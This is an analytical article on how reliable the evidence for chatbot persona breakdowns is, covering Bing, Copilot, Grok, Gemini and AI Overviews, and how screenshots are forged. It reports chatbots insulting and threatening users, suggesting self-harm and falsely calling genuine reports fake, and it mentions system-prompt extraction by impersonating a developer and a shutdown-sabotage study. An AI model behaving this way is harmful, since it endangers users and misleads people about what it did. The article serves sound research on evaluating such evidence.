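# How Good Is the Evidence on Chatbot Persona Breakdowns? Screenshots, Transcripts and Missing Base Rates

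## What a researcher would need to explain a breakdown

A persona breakdown is an episode in which a deployed chatbot departs sharply from its intended character, for example by threatening or insulting users or expressing despair. Such episodes drew wide attention in February 2023, when Microsoft opened a preview of a chatbot inside its Bing search engine and users began posting screenshots of it arguing with them. Much of the public evidence still consists of screenshots, copied text, journalists' logs and short statements from developers, almost always without a count of the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

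In one early case, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked Bing where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing, and Bing replied that the film was not out yet. According to *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say* (Pringle, 2023), Bing gave the day's date as February 12, 2023, but said this was before the film's release on December 16, 2022. When the user pointed out the contradiction, Bing still maintained that the film was not out, but now said the year was 2022. It also said the user's phone might have a virus and, some turns later, told the user, "You have not been a good user." Simon Willison, a software developer who copied out the highlights in *Bing* (2023), thought the screenshots were genuine because they fitted other reports of the time.

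The text allows several explanations for this. Bing may have retrieved a web page written before the film came out. Its model may have relied on training data that ended in 2021. Each contradiction became part of the input for the next reply, so the quarrel may have reinforced itself. Or the system may usually get the year right and have failed here by chance. To choose among these explanations, a researcher would want the search results, the developer's hidden instructions, the exact model and many repeat runs, very little of which appears in screenshots of a chat.

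### What counts as a breakdown

The definition depends on an intended character, and developers do not always publish one. For Bing, the closest thing is the "Sydney document", a system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model, usually hidden from the user) named after the chatbot's internal codename. A student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained it by posing as a developer at OpenAI, which supplied the underlying technology. Other people extracted nearly the same text by other methods, so Willison thinks the model did not invent it. The document called for replies that were "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and telling a user that he is wasting everyone's time departs from that however those words are read.

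Other cases are less clear, partly because the target may be vague. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the blogger Nostalgebraist's argument that training never defines the "assistant" coherently and leaves an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from patterns in its data. If that is right, the definition works best for obvious departures such as threats and abuse, and becomes unreliable when a reply is only odd.

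Bing's first answer about the film was only a factual error. The breakdown began with the scolding. Requested roleplay also falls outside the definition, since a chatbot that threatens a user who asked it to play a villain is following instructions. So do successful jailbreaks such as von Hagen's, which are inputs built to get round the developer's restrictions. They show that someone can beat the restrictions, but they are poor evidence about ordinary use. These distinctions are hard to apply to a fragment of text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like failures in AI systems, warn that apparent deception by a model is often hard to tell from role-play.

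PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* describes a borderline case. A Reddit user reported that he had convinced Bing that he was also an AI, called Daniel, and then announced that he would delete his own source code. Bing begged him not to leave. He hadn't asked for a performance or tried to extract forbidden content, so neither exclusion quite fits, but he wrote the melodrama that Bing continued. Whether this case counts as a breakdown depends on how strict the criteria are, and anyone who publishes a number of breakdowns has made many such choices.

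Persona drift is a model's gradual, measurable movement away from its default character during a conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked it in *The Assistant Axis* using the internal activations of three models with openly available weights. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Drift can therefore end in a breakdown, but it can also stop before the model gives a reply that a user would bother to post. Measuring drift this way requires the model's activations, which a screenshot doesn't contain.

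### What determines a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text in front of it; the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text in front of the model is the context, which covers much more than the user's last message. In symbols, with *r* for the reply:

$$r \sim p_v(r \mid s, h, d, m), \qquad \text{text shown to the user} = f(r)$$

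The letters stand for the following conditions.

- Model version (*v*). One product name can cover several models. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of answers to parents' questions about vitamin D, notes that the same chatbot name may lead to different models over time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because of excessive flattery, as Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, recounts. A screenshot that carries only the name GPT-4o does not separate the model before the update from the model after it.
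- System prompt (*s*). The Sydney document is an example. Developers can change such instructions without retraining the model.
- Earlier turns (*h*). These include the chatbot's own replies, so an early lapse of tone becomes material for later ones.
- Retrieved pages (*d*). When von Hagen asked Bing for its honest opinion of him, it searched for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply mentioned his tweets about the leaked document before calling him a potential threat. Without the search step, the hostility would seem to come from nowhere.
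- Memory and user settings (*m*). OpenAI lets ChatGPT users adjust warmth, enthusiasm and use of emoji, and write standing instructions. Instructions attached to a project, a separate workspace within ChatGPT, override the general ones, according to OpenAI's help pages. A user who once asked for blunt answers can post a blunt answer and leave out the request.
- Random sampling (the sign ~). Because each token is a weighted random draw, the same model with the same context may reply politely nine times and rudely the tenth.
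- Filters (*f*). Separate software may check the finished text and withhold or replace it. The user may then see a refusal that the model did not write, or miss a breakdown that it did.

Other fields that study chatbots have drawn up similar lists. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the CHART checklist, under which studies of chatbot health advice should report the model's name and version, the prompts, the route of access, the date and city of the queries, the use of separate chat sessions and the chatbot's complete output. The date can help identify the model when the interface does not display a version. Fewer than 40% of the 137 studies reviewed for the checklist reported basics such as the date or the number of chat sessions. Reddit users have less reason to keep such records than researchers writing for publication.

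Official reporting channels do not supply the missing information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems through which people can report flaws in AI products. Developers told the researchers that, to act on a report, they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location. Most of the systems collect only the model name or leave the other details to free-text fields.

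### What each kind of evidence preserves

The table sets the main kinds of evidence against the seven conditions. Individual cases can hold more or less than the typical one.

| Evidence | Model version | System prompt | Earlier turns | Retrieved pages | Memory and settings | Random sampling | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped screenshot | Rarely | No | Few or none | Rarely | No | No | No |
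| Full screenshots | If on screen | No | Yes | Links, if on screen | No | No | Visible notices only |
| Shared link | On some platforms | No | Yes, unless it covers one reply | Links, on some platforms | Not normally | No | Not normally |
| Full transcript | If the user noted it | No | Yes | Links, if copied | No | No | Visible notices only |
| Developer's internal log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settings only | Yes |
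| Developer's statement | If disclosed | If disclosed | Rarely | If disclosed | If disclosed | Rarely | If disclosed |

A shared link is a web page, hosted by the chatbot's provider, that displays a conversation to anyone with the address. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents it as a replacement for the "old and burdensome" screenshot, and it does keep more information, though how much varies by platform. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations from such links and recorded what each platform's pages contain. They could recover the model version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini but not for Claude or Perplexity, the time of each turn only for ChatGPT and Grok, and cited sources only for Perplexity and Grok. Their list of fields does not include the system prompt, stored memory or user settings. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled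 tasks in ChatGPT*, a user can also share a single response instead of the whole conversation, and deleting the chat removes the link.

A full transcript, meaning every visible turn in order, is easy to trust too much. It establishes what the user typed and what the chatbot replied, but like a cropped screenshot, it doesn't show the system prompt, memory or full text of retrieved pages.

The row for internal logs lists what a developer can record. Outsiders seldom learn what a particular company keeps or for how long. Developers' statements vary from detailed accounts to almost nothing. When Pringle asked Microsoft about Bing, the company replied that the system might make mistakes during the preview, and mentioned none of the conditions above. Even with a perfect log of one conversation, a researcher would need many runs from the same starting point to tell how much of the breakdown was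 due to chance.

### Counting breakdowns

Suppose eight of a man's buses came late this year, six of them on rainy days, and he concludes that rain delays buses. Eight is the numerator, the number of events. The denominator is the total number of trips. If he made 400 trips, the base rate of lateness, meaning how often it occurs across all trips, is 8 in 400, or 2%. Rain has a base rate too. If 300 of the 400 trips fell on rainy days, then 6 of 300 rainy trips and 2 of 100 dry trips were late. Both rates are 2%, so his buses were late no more often in the rain.

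Suppose he forgot two late buses on sunny days, because waiting in the sun did not bother him. The true rate on dry days is then 4%, twice the rate in the rain, so his complaint was backwards. This is selection bias, because the cases he reported differed systematically from the cases that occurred.

The denominator for a rate of chatbot breakdowns can be messages, conversations or users. If one of 50 replies in a conversation is hostile, the rate is one in 50 by message but one in one by conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how users scrutinise chatbot answers, includes a caution about this for its own data. It drew on a release of 129,584 shared conversations but analysed pairs of a chatbot's reply and the user message that follows, so the number of conversations is the wrong denominator for its results.

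Selection bias does not necessarily make publicly shared chats more lurid than others. Using OpenAI's moderation tool, Yan and colleagues found toxic content in 2.9% of user turns in their shared conversations, against a comparable published figure of 6.05% for WildChat, whose users received free chatbot access in exchange for their logs. The two collections also differ in platforms and period, so the gap does not isolate the effect of sharing. It is still a good reason not to apply a rate from one collection to another, or to all chatbot use.

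### Four claims about a breakdown

People who cite a breakdown may be making any of four claims, which need increasingly demanding evidence.

1. It happened. One authentic record is enough.
2. These conditions can produce it. Someone has to set up the stated conditions and obtain the behaviour again. A failed attempt settles less than a successful one, because the random draw may differ and the developer may have changed the model in the meantime.
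3. It happens this often. This takes a numerator and a denominator from the same body of use, and a rule for borderline cases like Daniel's.
4. These conditions make it more likely. This takes a comparison between the rate of breakdowns with the supposed trigger and the rate without it, with everything else as equal as possible.

The order is approximate. A laboratory experiment can show that a condition raises the rate of breakdowns without showing how often they happen in real use.

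Gupta and colleagues describe how researchers can observe a behaviour correctly but explain it wrongly. In one experiment, models sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut them down, which the researchers framed as a question of self-preservation. The sabotage did occur, but a later investigation traced much of it to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish the task. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming by AI systems with older attempts to teach apes language, and calls for fewer anecdotes and proper control conditions. For persona breakdowns, a control would be a set of similar conversations without the supposed trigger. Evidence of that quality is scarce. Jeong proposes a standard case report for odd model behaviour and grades the evidence in 20 cases on four levels. Most cases fall on the lowest two levels, with one controlled experiment and no independent replication.

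There is good evidence that the date dispute happened, and some evidence that the conditions can produce such a dispute. PC Gamer reported that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins read the Reddit post, asked Bing about a different film and got a similar quarrel. But people correct chatbots constantly, and neither episode shows how many of those corrections ended without hostility. Without that number, a researcher cannot tell whether contradiction triggered Bing's hostility or is just a common feature of conversations about facts.

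## Forged and cropped screenshots, and how to test them

The evidence for a Bing breakdown in February 2023 was usually a screenshot that a stranger had posted on Reddit or Twitter. The text in such a screenshot may be forged, or it may be genuine but the image leaves out context that would explain it.

### How a screenshot can mislead

The easiest forgery requires no image editing, because a browser's built-in developer tools let anyone change the text on a chatbot's page. Know Your Meme demonstrates the method on a tweet. The user right-clicks on the page and picks "Inspect Element", or presses F12 in Chrome, Edge or Firefox, and can then type new words over the old ones. The change appears only in that user's browser and disappears when the page is reloaded. A screenshot of the altered page still has the right font, colours and buttons, because the browser displays the new text in the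 same way as the old.

Forgers can also use image editors. In a warning about Bing screenshots, MakeUseOf put a real and a fake ChatGPT conversation side by side and estimated that such a forgery takes five minutes and basic Photoshop skills. It advises readers to look for mismatched fonts and misplaced interface elements, which can catch careless Photoshop work but not a change to the text of the page itself.

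Fake-chat generators are websites and apps where a user types both sides of a conversation and gets an image laid out like a familiar messaging app or chatbot. The template may be out of date or wrong in some detail, which can expose the forgery. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a collection of the notes that Twitter users attach to misleading posts, includes a June 2023 note from a user who doubted a supposed ChatGPT screenshot partly because ChatGPT does not begin its replies with "chatgpt:". A forger could avoid this mistake by checking the real site.

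Words that the chatbot really wrote can also deceive people. A user can tell it to answer as a villain, wait for a threat, and crop out the instruction. Something similar happened in early 2026 on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and people read. According to the Daily Dot, one X user published screenshots of how he had directed his bot to post a plan to "overthrow humanity". Forum readers saw the plan but not his instruction, so they couldn't tell from the post that it was requested roleplay rather than a breakdown.

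Finally, a user can ask for a new reply to the same message again and again, and post the strangest. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a hostile reply, the probability of getting at least one in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a hostile reply, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A screenshot of that one reply would leave out the 99 or so ordinary ones. It would still be good evidence that the chatbot can produce such a reply, but very poor evidence of what a user who asked once should expect.

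### The AI Overviews fakes of May 2024

The best-documented wave of fakes involved a search feature rather than a persona. On May 14, 2024, Google launched AI Overviews, which places a generated summary above the search results, in the United States. The case is still useful because real and forged screenshots spread together, and Google later said which of the best-known ones were fake.

Many of the screenshots were real. For *Glue on pizza?*, NBC News easily reproduced several of the viral errors, including an answer that called Barack Obama the first Muslim president, and found others, such as a claim that elephants have two feet. At the end of May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, acknowledged in a company blog post, *AI Overviews*, that the feature had recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza and had answered "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical article. The article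 had reappeared on the website of a geological software company, and hardly anyone had asked Google the question before.

Reid also wrote that people had shared "a large number of faked screenshots", some of them silly and others implying dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression. She wrote that "those AI Overviews never appeared."

News outlets reported one forgery as fact. It showed Google recommending a jump off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression, citing a Reddit user. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) first treated the result as real, then carried a correction on May 24. Four days later The New Daily (2024), an Australian news site, still listed the bridge among the advice users had received. Quartz listed it too, in an article that also quoted Reid's denial, and Android Authority repeated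 the bridge answer while reporting on her post. The forgery probably convinced people because it resembled a real failure, the advice about glue, which had come from a joke on Reddit.

The correction in the Times cites only a statement by a Google spokeswoman, and Reid's post does not explain how the company established that the overviews never appeared. Google also had a reason to call embarrassing images fake. Willison writes in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search* that he has heard that language model providers talk internally about "screenshot attacks", meaning bugs whose main danger is an embarrassing screenshot. But Reid admitted several embarrassing answers in the same post and named the topics she was denying, which makes her denial more credible than a blanket one. The spokeswoman's earlier statement grouped examples "that were doctored" with examples "that we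 couldn't reproduce", and failure to reproduce an answer is a much weaker reason to doubt it.

Google did not publish a count either. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* reported that Google said most of the shared screenshots were fake, a stronger claim than "a large number". The share of fakes remains unknown, even in this well-covered episode.

Reid encouraged anyone who came across such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This was weak advice by then, because Google had already made more than a dozen changes to the system, and NBC's reporters had found that the query about cheese no longer produced the glue answer. Answers can also vary by chance. *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how the Associated Press asked about edible wild mushrooms twice, about a week apart, and got different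 answers. By the end of May, a search could fail to reproduce the real glue advice as well as the fake bridge advice. Repeating a query works best early on, as NBC's reporters showed.

### Fakes among genuine failures in 2025 and 2026

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posts its replies publicly on X. In July 2025 it produced a series of antisemitic posts in which, PolitiFact reports, it named Hitler as the best person to deal with "anti-white hate" and embraced the name "MechaHitler". These real posts made fake ones easier to believe. On July 9 an X user attached a note to a screenshot of another supposed Grok message, preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2025): "Grok made wild statements yesterday but this one isn't one of them." The note's writer is anonymous, is not a professional fact-checker, and argues mainly that the message has no credible source, which makes forgery likely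 but doesn't prove it.

Moltbook provides firmer evidence. In early February 2026, screenshots of its agents discussing private channels and secret languages spread widely. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of AI, investigated three of the most viral. Two were linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist, according to Fortune (2026). A preprint by the researcher Ning Li examined six viral episodes from the forum. Complex reports that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Three were traced to accounts whose irregular posting times suggested human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify. Posting times are indirect evidence, since a person can prompt a post that a model then writes. Even so, in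 most of these cases readers had no good grounds for treating the screenshots as evidence of what AI agents do when left alone.

### How early observers authenticated the Bing screenshots

Willison and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubted the Bing screenshots before they accepted them. Willison wrote that Curious_Evolver's quarrel about the date looked like a prank. He accepted it because it fit with other reports and the user's comment history looked like an ordinary Reddit user's. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst he considered very reliable, had also met similar behaviour in his own sessions with Bing.

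The value of fit depends on how often fakes fit too. In odds form, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{genuine}\mid\text{fits})}{P(\text{fake}\mid\text{fits})}=\frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})}\times\frac{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fits}\mid\text{fake})}$$

Suppose that a reader starts with even odds and that 80% of genuine screenshots resemble the known cases. While the style is still obscure, perhaps 10% of fakes resemble them. The odds become eight to one, or about 89% in favour of a genuine image. Once everybody knows the style, 80% of fakes may resemble the known cases as well, and the odds stay even. (The percentages are invented, but the direction of the change does not depend on them.)

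Willison was writing on February 15, 2023, about a week after Microsoft announced the new Bing. A forger would have had little to copy then, so fit was a decent argument. It was already getting weaker, since Willison joked in the same post about putting Bing's "I have been a good Bing" on a T-shirt.

Judging by fit also favours typical cases over new ones, and this bias does not fade with time. A collection that relies on fit will therefore make breakdowns look more alike than they are. In July 2025 Grok replied to a question about Musk and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. The post later disappeared, and Grok told users that the screenshots were fake because "I don't respond in first person as Elon". This argument from fit was wrong. Kat Tenbarge, who reported the case in Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* (2025), had a screen recording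 of the original.

A genuine answer can also look forged because it resembles an earlier one. In May 2025 AI Overviews told users, "No, it is not 2025." Particle.news' *Google Patches AI Overviews After Falsely Reporting Year as 2024* (2025) reports that Google confirmed it had fixed the error. Without that confirmation, a sceptic could have taken the answer for an imitation of Bing's famous quarrel.

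Account history is weaker evidence than it seems. It can rule out a new account opened for a hoax, and it can reveal a motive, as it did with the marketers on Moltbook. But people with long, genuine histories also post jokes. NBC News noted that the musician Lil Nas X, for example, posted a seemingly fake AI Overview about depression. A sincere user may also share someone else's forgery.

Thompson's sessions are the best of Willison's reasons, because Thompson had access to Bing himself and did not depend on Curious_Evolver's honesty. They support the claim that Bing could behave this way, but they don't authenticate the particular words in the Reddit screenshots.

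Hubinger collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a post on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk. He wrote that he could not be certain all of them were real, but he was fairly sure they were because he had included only cases with screenshots, and because the cases shared failure modes and signs of machine-written text, such as repetition, that he thought a human would find hard to fake.

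Requiring screenshots excludes hearsay but not forgeries. The repetition in the text is a better argument for authenticity. In the date dispute, Bing describes the user as "wrong, confused, and rude" and itself as "right, clear, and polite", and it keeps making such matched lists for several turns. Few pranksters would have the patience to write that by hand, so the repetition suggests that a language model wrote it. But it doesn't show which model, or what instructions the model was given. A prankster could have used ChatGPT, which had been open to the public since November 2022. The same repetition could also appear if the user had asked for roleplay and cropped the request out of the screenshot.

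The shared failure modes have the same problem as Willison's argument from fit. Both collections also include the date dispute and Bing's reply to von Hagen, so a reader who treats one as confirming the other counts those cases twice. Hubinger was also looking for aggressive replies, which made some similarity inevitable.

The screenshots of the date dispute are still very probably genuine. They appeared before there was much of a style to imitate, and Thompson and Hutchins each got similar behaviour from Bing themselves. An image in the same style from a year later would deserve much less trust.

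### Why a chatbot's denial is not evidence

A user gave Bing a link to Willison's post, and Bing replied that it was "a fictional story" and that Willison had made up the conversation for entertainment. It made a similar claim about Benj Edwards, an Ars Technica reporter who had written about Bing's reaction to news of its leaked instructions. When Gareth Corfield of the Telegraph raised Edwards's article, Bing answered that the screenshots and transcripts were "fake and doctored" and called Edwards "a liar and a fraud". Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* found the accusation baseless.

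Bing could not check whether the reported conversations had happened. Its context in these cases included an unflattering article and a question about it, but no log of other people's conversations. In another exchange that Willison reproduces, Bing assured a user that it stored all its conversations and could recall the last one, then displayed an empty box. A firm denial is one likely way for a chatbot to continue text that contains an accusation.

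Confirmation from a chatbot is no better as evidence. In June 2025 somebody forged a screenshot of an X post in which Musk appeared to taunt the White House official Stephen Miller. When an X user asked Grok to check it, Grok answered that the post "likely existed", according to The Hill's *Musk rebukes Grok for verifying fabricated X post*. A month later Grok rejected genuine screenshots of its own reply about Epstein. Asking a chatbot about a screenshot produces another sample of the chatbot's output, which may be interesting in itself but does not help to authenticate the screenshot.

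### Ranking the checks

For a private conversation, where nobody but the user saw the screen, the available checks rank roughly as follows.

1. Shared link. The provider's own server supplies the text, so nothing the user types over the page in his browser reaches anyone else. The reader should still make sure that the address belongs to the provider and that the link covers the whole conversation. The page may also leave out replies that the user discarded along the way.
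2. Developer confirmation. A developer may have the log, and an admission is costly to make, so a company that confirms a specific embarrassing output is probably right. A denial deserves more caution. So does any statement that does not identify the output. In February 2023 a screenshot appeared to show Bing suggesting "Yes, I am. Heil Hitler!" as the next message for a user who called himself Adolf. Microsoft said that it had "taken immediate action", which sounded like confirmation. Later it reportedly said that the image showed a different chatbot, according to Dunhill (2023), in *Bing AI Reportedly Prompts Users To Be Antisemitic*.
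3. Screen recording. A recording is most useful if it shows the user reloading the page, since that wipes out simple edits in the browser, and then scrolling through the conversation from the start. A determined forger can fake this as well, with more work. Like a shared link, a recording does not reveal custom instructions unless the user opens the settings.
4. Independent witnesses. Other people can report that the chatbot treated them in a similar way. This supports the claim that it is capable of the behaviour, but they did not see the conversation in question.

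Fit with known cases, account history and the look of the image are all weaker than these tests, but they help in deciding which screenshots to doubt first.

The order changes for public posts, because thousands of people may have seen the same Grok reply on X, and their separate accounts of it are then worth more than a statement from xAI. The Global Investigative Journalism Network recommends the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, for finding deleted posts, and a reverse image search for finding forgeries that others have already exposed. Neither is much use for a private chat, because the archive has no copy of it and nobody will have exposed a new forgery yet.

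### What survives if some of the images are fake

Suppose a researcher collects 50 screenshots of chatbot breakdowns, and 10 of them (20%) are fake, but the researcher does not know which. This rate is assumed for illustration and is not an estimate for Bing or any other chatbot. The claim that breakdowns occurred still holds, and would hold even if 49 were fake, because one genuine case is enough to support it.

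Now suppose that eight of the 50 images show threats of violence, the most extreme feature in the collection. If the ten forgeries were spread evenly, one or two of the eight would be fake and about six real. If the forgeries were distributed at random, the chance that all eight threats were fake would be about one in 12 million, so the researcher might conclude that the chatbot certainly threatens people.

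But forgers do not choose their content at random. According to the Times, social media users competed to share outlandish answers from Google, and some doctored the results. O'Brien reports that the fakes purported to show "even more ridiculous answers" than the real ones. Nobody has counted them, and Reid's remark that some were merely silly suggests that not all were extreme in the same way. Still, someone who forges a screenshot has little reason to forge a dull one. With ten forgeries in the collection, the eight threats could all be fake or all be genuine, so the share of genuine images that contain a threat could be anything from zero to 20% (eight of 40). Narrowing that range would take more evidence than the 50 screenshots.

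Checking the eight images the claim depends on is more useful than checking a random sample of the 50. If a shared link or a specific admission by the developer authenticates even one of the eight, the chatbot did produce a threat, even if all the other images are forged.

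## What transcripts and journalists' logs preserve

Readers can use a full transcript to check whether the user asked for the behaviour, which a cropped screenshot rarely allows. Written descriptions can also leave out the user's messages. GBH (2023) reported that when the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien tried the new Bing in February 2023, it complained about past news coverage, insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. GBH's account quotes none of O'Brien's messages, so readers cannot tell whether he had been polite, probing or rude.

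### Where the tone changed in Kevin Roose's transcript

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing for two hours in the same month, and the paper published the whole transcript. Bing told him that it wanted to be alive, declared its love for him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. Readers can look up what he had typed before each change of tone. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, did this in a close reading, a method from literary studies. Pringle (2023), in *‘I want to be alive 😈’*, gave the order of topics in a news report. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, measured how predictable Roose's messages were. The main turning points are these:

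| What Roose typed | What Bing then wrote | Source |
|---|---|---|
| He asked how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like | It dropped its formal style and wondered how the northern lights would make it feel | Roine and colleagues |
| He asked whether it had a "shadow self", Carl Jung's idea of a repressed, hidden side | It said it wanted to be free, powerful and alive | Pringle |
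| He asked what destructive acts might satisfy that self | It listed acts such as hacking websites, then accused him of being manipulative | Burden and colleagues; Pringle |
| He asked whether the names it had given for its trainers were real | It said they were not, and complained that its trainers hid things from it | Roine and colleagues |
| He suggested that its makers feared it would become too powerful | It agreed and proposed three ways it could harm people | Roine and colleagues |
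| He said that he trusted and liked it | It said it was called Sydney and was in love with him | Roine and colleagues |
| He asked for help with buying a rake | It gave shopping advice, then returned to love | GBH |

The accounts disagree about where the trouble began. Pringle looks at what Bing claimed to want and puts the start at the question about the shadow self. Roine and colleagues look at style and put the first shift earlier, after four questions that assumed Bing had feelings or wishes. Bing had departed from a search engine's usual style when it wondered about the northern lights, but few people would have posted that as a breakdown.

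Burden and colleagues offer a more mechanical way to find the turning points. They ran the transcript through Llama 2, a language model with openly available weights, and gave each of Roose's messages a score:

$$\widehat{CC}_i = -\log p_L(u_i \mid h_{i-1})$$

Here *u* is Roose's message at turn *i*, *h* is the conversation before it, and *p* is the probability that Llama 2 assigns to the message. The more surprising the message, the higher the score. The score jumped when Roose first mentioned the shadow self, when he asked Bing to embrace it, and when he encouraged Bing to imagine destructive acts. It fell for a while when he changed the subject or asked Bing to return to search.

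These jumps agree with Pringle's account but support it less strongly than they seem to. The score adds up how surprising each word is, so longer messages tend to score higher. In a sample from a separate collection of about 40,000 test conversations, Burden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.949 between the complexity of users' messages and their length. One example of a simple message is "What stresses you out?", while the example of a complex one has more than 20 words. The jumps in Roose's conversation may therefore mark places where he typed more. Burden and colleagues also take the score's rise during the declarations of love as a sign that such emotional language is improbable, but the score covers only Roose's messages, and the emotional language was Bing's.

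The full transcript also shows which of Bing's responses Roose requested. He asked Bing to imagine destructive acts, so the list it produced is close to requested roleplay, but he did not ask for a declaration of love. He said he trusted and liked Bing only after it asked whether he did. He then tried repeatedly to change the subject, but Bing kept going back to it. This persistence is the transcript's best evidence of a breakdown, because Roose had stopped supplying the theme. Roine and colleagues write that the request about the rake finally broke the cycle. But GBH reports that after the shopping advice Bing wrote "I just want to love you", so the return to normal was brief.

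It is harder to say whether any particular question caused a change. Roine and colleagues attribute the shifts to next-word prediction, in which emotional questions draw emotional answers. This is plausible, but the model produced its dull answers in the same way, so the explanation does not tell us why the tone changed at one turn and not at another. The effect of a question is the difference

$$P(\text{change}\mid h,u)-P(\text{change}\mid h,u')$$

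where *u* is what Roose asked and *u′* is something else he might have asked at the same point. The transcript contains one draw under *u* and none under *u′*.

A full transcript can help a reader check whether personal questions prompted the chatbot's changes of tone, because it also includes the personal questions that got ordinary answers. Suppose that three quarters of Roose's messages were personal questions. A change of tone at a random point would then follow a personal question three times in four, so finding one there would be weak evidence that the question prompted it. A reader could compare how many personal questions got ordinary answers with how many preceded a change of tone. Neither Roine and colleagues nor Burden and colleagues report how many got ordinary answers.

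### A disputed Copilot conversation

Nobody disputes that Roose was steering Bing, but a year later a user and Microsoft disagreed about whether the user had steered the chatbot. In February 2024 Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, posted an exchange in which he asked Copilot, the renamed Bing chatbot, whether he should "end it all". Copilot told him that he had a lot to live for, then suggested in the same reply that perhaps he did not.

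Microsoft investigated this and similar posts and blamed "a small number of prompts that were intentionally crafted to bypass our safety systems", according to *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024). Fraser told Davalos and Bass that nothing he did was "particularly sneaky or tricky". Nobody could tell which account was right from the viral excerpt, which contained a short question and an alarming answer.

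Fraser had shared the whole conversation, and Gizmodo's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Calls Itself the Joker and Suggests a User Self-Harm* found evidence in it for both sides. Fraser sent more than two dozen questions on different topics in a single message, apparently to confuse the chatbot. He also wrote as if Copilot had already said it considered itself the Joker, the villain from the Batman comics, though he had never asked it about the character. This supports Microsoft. A headline saying that Copilot called itself the Joker implies that it chose the role, when Fraser's message had suggested it.

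Gizmodo also found that Copilot had behaved strangely from the start. Fraser opened by asking it not to use emojis because they gave him panic attacks. Copilot promised to stop, used them in all six of its replies, and claimed to be a human prankster who found his phobia hilarious. Gizmodo notes that chatbots often do what they are told not to do, so the first emoji may have been an ordinary mistake. But the mockery was not an ordinary mistake, and Fraser did not invite it by asking Copilot to leave out emojis.

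Still, the request may not have been entirely innocent. Davalos and Bass describe a Reddit user who made nearly the same request, citing post-traumatic stress disorder, and got similar abuse. Digital Trends counts the emoji prompt among the "viral prompts", and a person who types a viral prompt probably wants a strange answer. So Fraser could have been testing Copilot without using anything he would call a trick.

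How much of a reply a news outlet quotes also affects how it reads. Davalos and Bass say that Copilot's reply about ending it all finished with a devil emoji. Gizmodo quotes more of the same reply, in which Copilot adds that it can say anything it wants and that Fraser cannot tell whether it is being honest. With these lines included, the cruelty reads more like a villain showing off his power over the listener. That changes what a researcher would try to explain, although it doesn't make the reply any safer for a person in distress.

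On balance, the claim about the Joker is poor evidence of an unprompted breakdown, and the mockery about emojis is fairly good evidence of one. The reply about ending it all is harder to classify because its meaning depends on whether the suggestion about the Joker came before it, and Gizmodo's account does not give the order. Readers could check the order by following Gizmodo's link to the full conversation, but not from summaries alone. In the OECD's incident monitor, OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Chatbot Generates Harmful Responses to Sensitive Prompts* (2024) accepts Microsoft's explanation, while OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Issues Harmful and Suicidal Responses to Users* (2024) doubts it.

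### The Gemini shared link

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults. Gemini suddenly generated a message calling him a burden on society and asking him to die. His sister, sitting beside him, also saw the message, according to CBS News.

Screenshots of Gemini's reply appeared on Reddit with a link to the conversation on Google's own site, where anyone could read the earlier turns. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells user trying to get help with their homework* describes Gemini answering normally until around 20 questions in. A link to a single response, which ChatGPT allows, would have left those turns out. AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* records the page's address, which helps researchers as long as the page stays online.

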